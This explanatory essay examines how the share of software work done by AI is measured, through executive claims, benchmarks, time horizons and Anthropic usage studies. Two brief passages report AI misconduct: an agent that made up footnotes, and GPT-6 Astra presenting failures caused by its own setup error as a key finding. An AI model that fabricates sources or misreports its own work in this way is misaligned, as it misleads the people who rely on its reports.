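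The most widely quoted percentages come from chief executives. In April 2026, Google's Sundar Pichai said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. The share had been about 30% a year earlier and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). Pichai described the code as generated by AI and approved by engineers. It is unclear from that description whether half a line of autocomplete counts, or how Google treats code that an engineer corrects before approving it. The rise from 30% to 75% would be good evidence of change if Google counted the same way throughout, but readers can't check that from the claim itself.

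### Amodei's 90% forecast

Outsiders have checked one executive's forecast unusually thoroughly. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

Six months later, Amodei put the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude at "70, 80, 90%". In October, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. News articles then reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

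Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the forecast. He concluded that it hadn't come true, and gave three estimates:

- about 50% of merged lines across the whole company
- about 90% of merged lines on some teams, though only a minority of them
- probably closer to 90% than 50% if the count includes all code that was of any use, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away

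Both company-wide estimates can be right, as the hypothetical team's 60% and 90% were, because throwaway scripts may add up to far more lines than the merged code.

Greenblatt therefore had to decide which code to count in a fair test of the forecast. He included code for the sort of work that Anthropic's employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. He excluded code that models produce during training and code that is really training data. One-off code that nobody merges probably didn't count either. Ideally, he would have included some kinds of unmerged code, but he thought they would be hard to measure.

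The rule favors Amodei in one important way. If AI makes code easier to produce and staff therefore build many more web pages for viewing experiment results, all of those pages count, because people sometimes build them by hand. The rule thus allows a growing task list, but only for kinds of work that people already did. Greenblatt also read the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone, although Amodei had spoken of "the code" in general. He thought the prediction would look substantially worse across professional software engineering, and Sonar's 42% for 2025 supports his view.

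Greenblatt estimated the 50% figure from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, without access to the company's logs. He rejected one employee's public claim that the figure was 90%. Anthropic's later data make his estimate plausible. The company now puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, and a straight line between those points passes through roughly 45% in October 2025. Adoption needn't follow a straight line, but a company-wide average of 90% that autumn would be very hard to reconcile with "more than 80%" seven months later.

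Greenblatt was more troubled by how Amodei handled the miss than by the miss itself. Amodei had qualified his claim when Benioff pressed him, but he never clearly corrected it, and he had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more formal, such as the technical report that comes with a new model, and to explain how it was measured. Greenblatt also defended Amodei against some of his critics, because many had changed "may" to "will" in the twelve-month part of the forecast and because he wanted company heads to keep making predictions that people could check.

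### When Anthropic reached 90%

Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. The figure of more than 80% dates from month 14, within that period. The true share may already have been close to 90%, depending on how many of the remaining lines came from ordinary software or from Claude's unrecorded work.

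A clearer 90% figure followed in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from the prospectus. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic said in an amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so this is a more serious commitment than a remark on stage.

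Amodei's own company reached his predicted 90% eight months to a year after the end of the window he gave. Elsewhere, the main figures vary much more.

| Share | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | 金融界 |
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production at Anthropic and attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| 75% | April 2026 | New code at Google that AI generated and engineers approved | Kanchwala |
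| 42% | 2025 | AI users' own estimates of code that AI generated or significantly assisted | EconoTimes |
| Over 40% | September 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub with a first draft by a detectable agent | Rojas |
| 29% | End of 2024 | Open-source Python functions by US developers | Daniotti et al. |
| 10% | May 2026 | Pull requests in critical open-source software with an agent as co-author | AI World |
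| 5% | July 2026 | Commits to heavily used open-source packages with an AI label | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the top three rows describe companies that build AI and have strong reasons to use it heavily, while the bottom two count only work that someone chose to label.

### Why 90% of the lines isn't 90% of the work

Greenblatt guessed that when AI writes 90% of the code, each engineer gets less than twice as much done, although that share might suggest a tenfold gain. His main reason was that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value, which raises the AI-written share much more than it raises useful output. He also suspected that staff at an AI company might use AI wherever they could, partly to learn how to get the most from it and partly to test their own product.

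One reader of Redwood Research's article doubted that the gain could be less than twofold and expected at least fourfold. Engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, the reader argued, so a gain that small would mean that quality had collapsed. But well-made code can still matter little. A tidy web page that displays experiment results may pass every review, even though nobody would have spent a day building it by hand. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the added code would have been worth writing without AI, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

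AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same job, for instance by adding comments and checks for errors that can't occur. Its share of the lines then overstates its share of the work, measured by the lines a person would have needed. The correction is smaller when AI's share is high than when it is in the middle of the range. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person, a reported 90% falls to 82%, and a reported 50% falls to 33%. If it uses three times as many, the 90% falls to 75%.

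As with tickets, the difficulty of what is left to people could matter much more. In the online shop, AI might write 90 lines that display a calendar and test it, while an engineer writes the ten lines that stop the shop from charging a customer twice when a delivery date changes. If those ten lines take most of the week, AI has written 90% of the code but saved less than half of the time. Alternatively, an agent might solve the hard problem and the engineer might make only a few trivial edits. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the tasks themselves, or at the hours people spend on them.

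Greenblatt favored keeping the measure. He argued that nobody knows how to convert an AI-written share into a speed-up, but that the share of merged lines has some predictive value and is much easier to track than the speed-up itself. That seems right for one company that keeps its method constant. Wordy code alone can't explain Anthropic's rise from a few percent to more than 80% in fifteen months, which coincided with real changes in how its engineers worked. The share becomes a weaker signal if managers turn it into a target. Semafor reports that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, and engineers under that kind of pressure can raise the share by having AI write more tests.

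It also gets weaker as the share approaches 100%. According to an AI-generated brief from 金融界, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the 2024 average. If Claude wrote about 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be roughly 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed per day in 2024. People probably typed little of that remainder, as with the smaller one in the company's second-quarter figures. The last few points of the AI-written share would then depend mainly on how well Anthropic attributes code, and hardly at all on how much its engineers still write by hand.

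## Estimating what AI can do without help

The share of code that AI writes depends partly on how much work people choose to give it. To try to estimate capability separately from that choice, researchers give a model a sample of programming tasks to do without help and check which results are good enough to use.

To turn a test score into a share of an occupation's work, researchers also need to know how much working time goes into each kind of task. They have to decide how often AI must succeed before a kind of task counts as automatable, and check that the AI costs less than a person. Most researchers publish the test score and leave these steps to their readers.

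### How the required success rate changes the answer

Suppose a team spends 30% of its working time on tasks that an engineer finishes in under an hour, 40% on tasks of one to eight hours, and 30% on longer tasks. Suppose also that a model succeeds on 95% of the short tasks, 80% of the middle ones and 50% of the long ones.

| Human time per task | Share of work time | AI's success rate | Automatable at a 90% bar | Automatable at an 80% bar |
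|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 30% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 to 8 hours | 40% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Over 8 hours | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All work | 100% | 75.5% | 30% | 70% |

With the same test results, the model can automate either 30% or 70% of the work, and at a 50% bar the answer would be 100%. The expected success rate is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.755.

If the team gave the model all of its work, the model would do about three quarters of it correctly. The team would save less than three quarters of its work, because someone would still have to check the results to find the errors.

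An average success rate of 80% on the middle tasks could mean that AI has an 80% chance on each of them, or that it always succeeds on four fifths of them and always fails on the rest. In the second case, a team that learns to recognise the tasks AI can do could hand over another 32% of its working time at any bar. At the 90% bar, it could then hand over 62% of its time instead of 30%. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by running each task several times.

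A team can calculate the minimum success rate it needs from costs instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Suppose a task takes $400 of an engineer's time, an AI attempt costs $30, and checking the result costs $80. If the check catches every failure and the engineer then does the task from scratch, using AI costs $110 plus $400 times the failure rate. That is less than $400 if the AI succeeds more than 27.5% of the time.

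Without the check, failures reach customers. If each failure costs $5,000 on average, AI has to fail less than 7.4% of the time to be worth using. A team might therefore sensibly give an agent a task it usually fails when its work will be checked, but refuse to fully delegate a task it completes successfully 90% of the time.

That calculation requires the cost of a failure, which a success rate leaves out. The podcast Justified Posteriors discussed the results of GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks. Catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, caused 2.7% of AI's losses to human experts. The human graders agreed only 70% of the time on which piece of work was better, so a small lead on such a test may not mean much.

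Good weights are hard to find as well. The time-use surveys sort an engineer's hours by activity, such as debugging or meetings, but don't record how long each whole task took. Filling in the table's first column of percentages for a real team will probably require guessing or going through the team's old tickets.

### Asking raters instead of testing

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an influential early estimate for language models, relied on ratings by people and, separately, by GPT-4 instead of tests. They rated the tasks in the US government's O*NET database, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for it without loss of quality. They also marked tasks that would meet this standard only with extra software built around the model. About 15% of all US work tasks qualified with the model alone, and between 47%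 and 56% with the extra software.

A high rating doesn't mean that AI can do a task unaided, because a programmer may still need half the usual time to do it. Most of the exposure also depended on software that the raters had to imagine. Some of that software now exists for programmers as coding agents, so a rating from 2023 may be badly out of date. But raters can cover a whole occupation with little effort, including work that is hard to test, such as asking the online shop's managers what they mean by "delivery day".

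*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against sampling test tasks from the whole economy. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where the researchers expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and software engineering. They point out that many tasks in other fields already don't justify the price of a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This selection makes sense for comparing expensive models, but a GDPx score can't be converted into a share of all work, because Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate.

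### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise and compared their times with AI models' results on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find it, the researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

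log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(*T*)

Here *T* is the time a person needs, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. With a larger *b*, the success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 10 to the power of *a*/*b*.

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and it will also fail some much shorter ones, so it can't do everything an engineer does in that time. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can work, since an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person.

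Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the test could measure. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

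METR published its next big update in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that measurement was becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the doubling time of horizons at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. Cotra says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

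The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

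Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's horizons are far above 30 minutes, so this affects the interpretation of the early part of METR's trend more than the recent part.

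Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how posts that share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Estimating that proportion from the graph would also require the weights and the bar from the invented example. A one-week horizon doesn't show what share of a team's time goes into tasks shorter than a week, and few managers would accept unchecked work from an agent that fails half the time.

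### From passing tests to merging code

Until early 2026, the usual test of coding ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the codebase from before the problem was fixed. It then edits the code, and the edit counts as a solution if it passes automated tests that the model can't see. By late 2025, the best models solved about four fifths of the problems.

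Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a model that scores 80% could be better or worse than that at fixing real bugs. Two models a few points apart may be equally good.

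Code that passes even perfect tests may not be code that a team wants. An agent could make the online shop's delivery-date feature work by copying 300 lines from elsewhere in the codebase, but a careful reviewer would send the pull request back. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether the person who maintains a project would merge the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', but even the top score was far below what leading models had reached on SWE-bench Verified a year earlier.

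Another way to avoid familiar problems is to use code that has never been public. For Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), companies licensed out their private codebases, and agents had to complete tasks such as calculating taxes, getting billing right or migrating customers. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But there were only ten tasks, with eight attempts per task for each combination of model and tool, so going from always failing one task to always passing it would raise a model's score by ten percentage points.

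The private tasks may be harder, so the gap between 80% on public problems and 39% on private ones doesn't measure how much models had memorised. Both results still make it risky to treat a high score on public bug fixes as the share of a company's tickets an agent could close.

General rankings of AI models can mislead people about programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index of overall ability, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The scores rank models but don't correspond to percentages of work.

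### Whole projects and real jobs

Larger units of work are closer to what people are paid for. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of real paid freelance projects. An AI's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

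Most of the projects involve work such as design, video and animation, so the index is weak evidence about software engineering. It is better evidence of how quickly AI is improving. Within about a year, the 2.5% figure from late 2025 was badly out of date as evidence that AI could pass tests but not do paid work.

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his job. One was to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. Claude Code soon produced a website that ran and looked good, but it lacked some features, and many of its predictions differed vastly from the real model's. Ho judged it unusable and estimated a 10% chance that an agent would succeed on its first try by the end of 2026. The agents also failed to write an acceptable newsletter article or to copy a finished one from Google Docs to the web, and one of them made up the footnotes.

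Epoch then built a larger version with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research planning and building interactive data tools. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch compared the results with the standard it expects from its staff.

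In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a human had submitted it. They warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It didn't notice its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

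In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's general index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a firm that accepted that level would have counted the task as automatable.

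AI completed none of the 11 tasks in October, but if those tasks had been a random sample of Epoch's work, that result would still have been compatible with AI being able to do up to about 24% of it (at 95% confidence, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The remaining list therefore over-represents work that AI can't yet do, and it will continue to if Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models pass them. Most of the tasks also weren't programming, and the strongest models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

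### Smooth or sudden automation

If AI succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some length and fails at nearly all longer ones, each improvement will take over a new block of work quite suddenly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a crashing wave in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They contrast it with a rising tide, in which success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, and AI gets somewhat better at all tasks at once.

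To find out which is closer to the truth, they started from the same government list of occupational tasks used in the early exposure ratings. They kept the text-based tasks on which GPT-4 estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time, and wrote realistic examples of each. More than 40 models attempted the examples. People with experience in the relevant job then rated the answers on a nine-point scale and estimated how long the work would take a person. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits.

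The preliminary results, from more than 17,000 ratings, support the "rising tide" view. The average success rate was about 60%, and making a task ten times longer lowered it by only 7.6 percentage points. Across all the models, the fitted curve gives a success rate of about 63% on one-hour tasks and 56% on ten-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues used the same kind of equation as METR, with a *b* of 0.31. For comparison, suppose another set of tasks has a *b* of 2, so success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks get about five times longer. In both cases, models' time horizons become eight times longer in a year.

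| Success rate before | A year later, gentle curve (*b* = 0.31) | A year later, steep curve (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |
| 80% | 84% | 96% |

At that pace, a task that AI fails half the time would reach an 80% success rate within a year on the steep curve, but would take nearly five years on the gentle curve. A short doubling time is therefore not enough to tell whether a given worker's tasks are about to change. Mertens and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to METR's latest figure, yet success rates in their data rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

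If that trend continued, AI would reach 80% to 95% success at the minimally sufficient level on most text-based tasks by 2029. Mertens and colleagues treat this as the fast end of what is possible, because computing power and methods may not keep advancing at the recent rate. Near-perfect results would take several more years, and that delay may matter more than the average success rate for work where errors are serious, such as code that charges customers' cards.

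The method may partly explain why task length has only a gentle effect. Raters estimated the length of each task, and random errors in those estimates make any real effect of length look weaker. They also judged each answer by reading it and imagining a manager's reaction. An automated test runs the code and can expose mistakes that a reader would miss, which are more likely in longer answers.

The average also covers everything from management to social work. In about a quarter of the occupational groups, the success rate clearly fell as tasks got longer, by 6 to 23 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. In the others, the researchers couldn't detect an effect. They warn that the slope in one field doesn't apply to another, so success could well fall faster with task length in programming than it does on average. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

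A "superior" score of 9, one of the stricter quality levels, means better than the average human worker, so many employees would fall short of it. Fortune (2026) reported that AI's chance of scoring a 9 never exceeded 50%, whatever the length of the task. It relied on this high standard to draw the gloomier conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that need several steps, creativity or precision.

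Smooth progress in AI capability can change work suddenly. A team that requires 90% success will keep doing a task itself while AI improves from 60% to 89%, and may hand the whole task to AI a few months later. Epoch's chart-making task followed roughly this pattern. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as AI reaches the standard they set for people.

### What the tests leave out

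Researchers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they tend to choose tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. Much of an engineer's work has neither. At the online shop, the request for a delivery date might be three vague sentences from a manager, and the engineer who handles it may remember why the team abandoned a similar feature two years ago. Newman argues that engineers learn from each task, but most tests start the model afresh every time.

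METR's November update included some less tidy work. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's own researchers found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that training relies heavily on rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. This has worked very well for coding and mathematics, but is harder when success takes months to confirm or depends on taste.

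The objection is strongest for people who decide what to build. Coding tests come fairly close to measuring the work of programmers, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines narrowly as people who work from others' specifications, but they omit much more of the work of developers who have to figure out what customers need. A score of 49% on mergeable changes might therefore be a reasonable first guess at the share of a programmer's coding tasks that AI can do without help, but far too high for a developer's whole job. Records of real coding sessions provide a separate check on both estimates.

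Newer tests are starting to cover some of what the older ones leave out. Epoch gave models the background information a new employee would get, and Specific Labs used private codebases with each company's own conventions. Epoch and METR have also developed MirrorCode, a test made of long coding tasks, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses. Models do worse on several of these tests than on the older ones, as expected if the objection is right.

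However, a lower score may only mean a delay. In his February article for Epoch AI, Ho noted that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking on things, but were growing at about the same rate. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so screen-based work would trail the headline figure by around three years at two doublings a year, or by less than two years at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Agents couldn't copy an article into a web page, but they may be able to by 2028.

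The rise on the Remote Labor Index is further evidence that AI can improve quickly outside tidy coding tests, though freelancers' clients usually describe what they want. AI may also learn to do work that the tests currently omit. A high score doesn't necessarily make an engineer unnecessary, because that depends on much more than capability. For the work that relies most on judgement, there is no trend to extend yet, because the only result is a score of zero, from METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed tests useful.

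## Recording what engineers hand over

Engineers decide many times a day whether to give a task to an AI agent, and their coding tools log what happens next. Researchers use these logs, along with surveys, to measure how much work engineers hand over. This differs from estimating what AI can do, and from measuring the share of human work or jobs it has displaced.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

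In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, and published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, staff used Claude in about 60% of their work, roughly double the share they remembered from a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

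The 0–20% figure is the lowest of five answer bands in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, not an average. People who could hand over nothing therefore chose the same answer as people who could hand over 19%. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, with some allowing light oversight and others ruling out any checking. In the interviews, engineers described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, so they could use it for most of their work while rarely leaving it to complete a task alone.

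Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including dashboards, extra documentation and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Claude assisted with 59% of their work overall, so if these percentages refer to working time, about 16 of every 100 hours went to new work (0.27 × 59). Claude helped with 43 of the other 84 hours, or about 51% of the work staff would have done anyway.

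The survey probably over-represents enthusiasts. About half of the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest were the 31% who replied to direct messages. The answers weren't anonymous, and all the respondents worked for the company that sells Claude.

The transcripts record work without relying on anyone's memory. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of about 10 to 21, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts about building new features rose from 14% to 37%. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they show the mix of work but not the total amount.

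All of this predates the models that made agents much more useful in late 2025, so the 0–20% figure is probably well out of date. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. One engineer can run several agents at once, and an agent's hour may produce far more or far less than a person's, so this ratio doesn't mean that AI did six sevenths of the work.

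According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the waiting matters mainly if it delays something the company needs.

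### Automation, augmentation and observed exposure

Anthropic also studies how its customers use Claude by having Claude classify anonymised conversations for a series of reports called the Economic Index. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the person asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. The person may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or come back with short requests for changes. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if the person learns something, develops work together with Claude or asks for its feedback. In the January edition, Anthropic classified just over half of the conversations on its chat site as augmentation, and most of the requests from companies' own software as automation.

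The Index classifies only the conversation. If an engineer asks for the online shop's delivery-date feature in one message and then spends the afternoon reading the code, the Index still counts the exchange as automation. Its standard for automation is therefore lower than full delegation.

Automation can also rise because people switch tools, even if they ask for the same things. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds with Claude in the chat products but sent a single prompt for similar requests in Claude Code.

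In March 2026, Anthropic used this data to score occupations on a measure it calls observed exposure. It started with the tasks in the government's O*NET database and kept those that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model. A task counts as covered if people use Claude for it enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half weight. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time.

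Suppose programmers spend half their time on tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely, 30% on tasks where Claude assists and 20% on tasks with hardly any Claude use. In simplified form, their score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

Computer programmers had the highest real score of any occupation, at 75%. The wider category of computer and mathematical jobs scored only 33%, although language models could in theory speed up 94% of its tasks, according to the earlier ratings. The gap between 75% and 33% makes sense if programmers mostly write code to other people's specifications and much of the wider category does not.

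A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of programmers' work. Augmentation counts for half by convention, so the same score could mean that people automate three quarters of the work and use no AI for the rest, or that they automate half and get help with the other half. On the other hand, the measure misses everything programmers do with other companies' models.

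When Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, their answers were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, partly because respondents use AI more than most people. But the answers aren't evidence that any job can be done without people. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in July that no occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude.

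### How often sessions succeed

Neither the Index nor observed exposure measures whether Claude did the task well. Anthropic has Claude read each of its own staff's coding sessions and judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such task began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that caused the crashes, and Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days.

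A Claude judge can overrate Claude's work, and its ratings miss bugs that appear weeks after the session ends. It also counts a lack of corrections as evidence of success, so the success rate would rise if engineers checked less. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the rate in the short term. Still, none of these problems seems large enough by itself to explain a rise from about 26% to 76%, especially as models' scores on independent tests also rose quickly in those months.

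In a much larger study of customers' sessions, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A session counted as a "verified success" only if Claude judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time.

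Neither number is clearly right. A partial success could still leave the engineer with most of the work, while the strict measure misses people who got what they wanted and closed the window without saying so. Managers scored slightly higher than software workers on verified success, and Anthropic suggests this may partly be because managers are more likely to confirm they are satisfied.

In the same study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This split fits the staff interviews, in which engineers said they kept most of the high-level design for themselves. It also shows how a team could hand over nearly all its coding and still direct the work.

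### How much agent code people keep

Researchers can check an agent's work without an AI judge by measuring how much of its code developers keep. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who work on public GitHub repositories and chose to share their logs. They replayed every edit the agent made and compared the result with the code in the commit. In the first release, in April 2026, 44% of the agents' code survived into commits. In the September release, which has almost 18,000 sessions, 59% did.

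Better agents may explain part of that increase, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Discarded code can also be useful, since a developer may ask for a rough version to test an idea, then throw it away and ask for a proper one.

The survival rate is probably too high for agent work as a whole, because sessions that developers abandon without committing anything are missing from the dataset. Baumann and colleagues tested how much this could matter using their AI-generated ratings of session success, which averaged 73 out of 100. If developers had abandoned 30% of all sessions and each of those scored zero, the average would be 51.

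In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, and in 25%, people wrote every line. Agents still did useful work in the second group, such as explaining code and finding bugs, so measuring only the share of lines written by AI would miss this work.

Users supervised the agent closely even in sessions where it wrote nearly everything. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken, a rate similar to that in other sessions. The agents stopped to ask for clarification only about 3% of the time. Much of the users' guidance therefore came after the agent had already done something they didn't want.

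### Whether reviewed work counts as automated

A task can arguably count as automated even if a human checks the work. Engineers reviewed each other's code long before agents existed, and when someone approved a junior engineer's pull request, people still said the junior had done the task. By the same standard, an agent has done the task if its pull request passes the same review.

That argument assumes review is much less work than writing the code. A manager can check this by recording how long review takes alongside how long the same kind of task used to take. This comparison is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

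Engineers are also handing code review to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Many teams evidently do both, so the 47% doesn't measure how many organisations have stopped using human reviewers.

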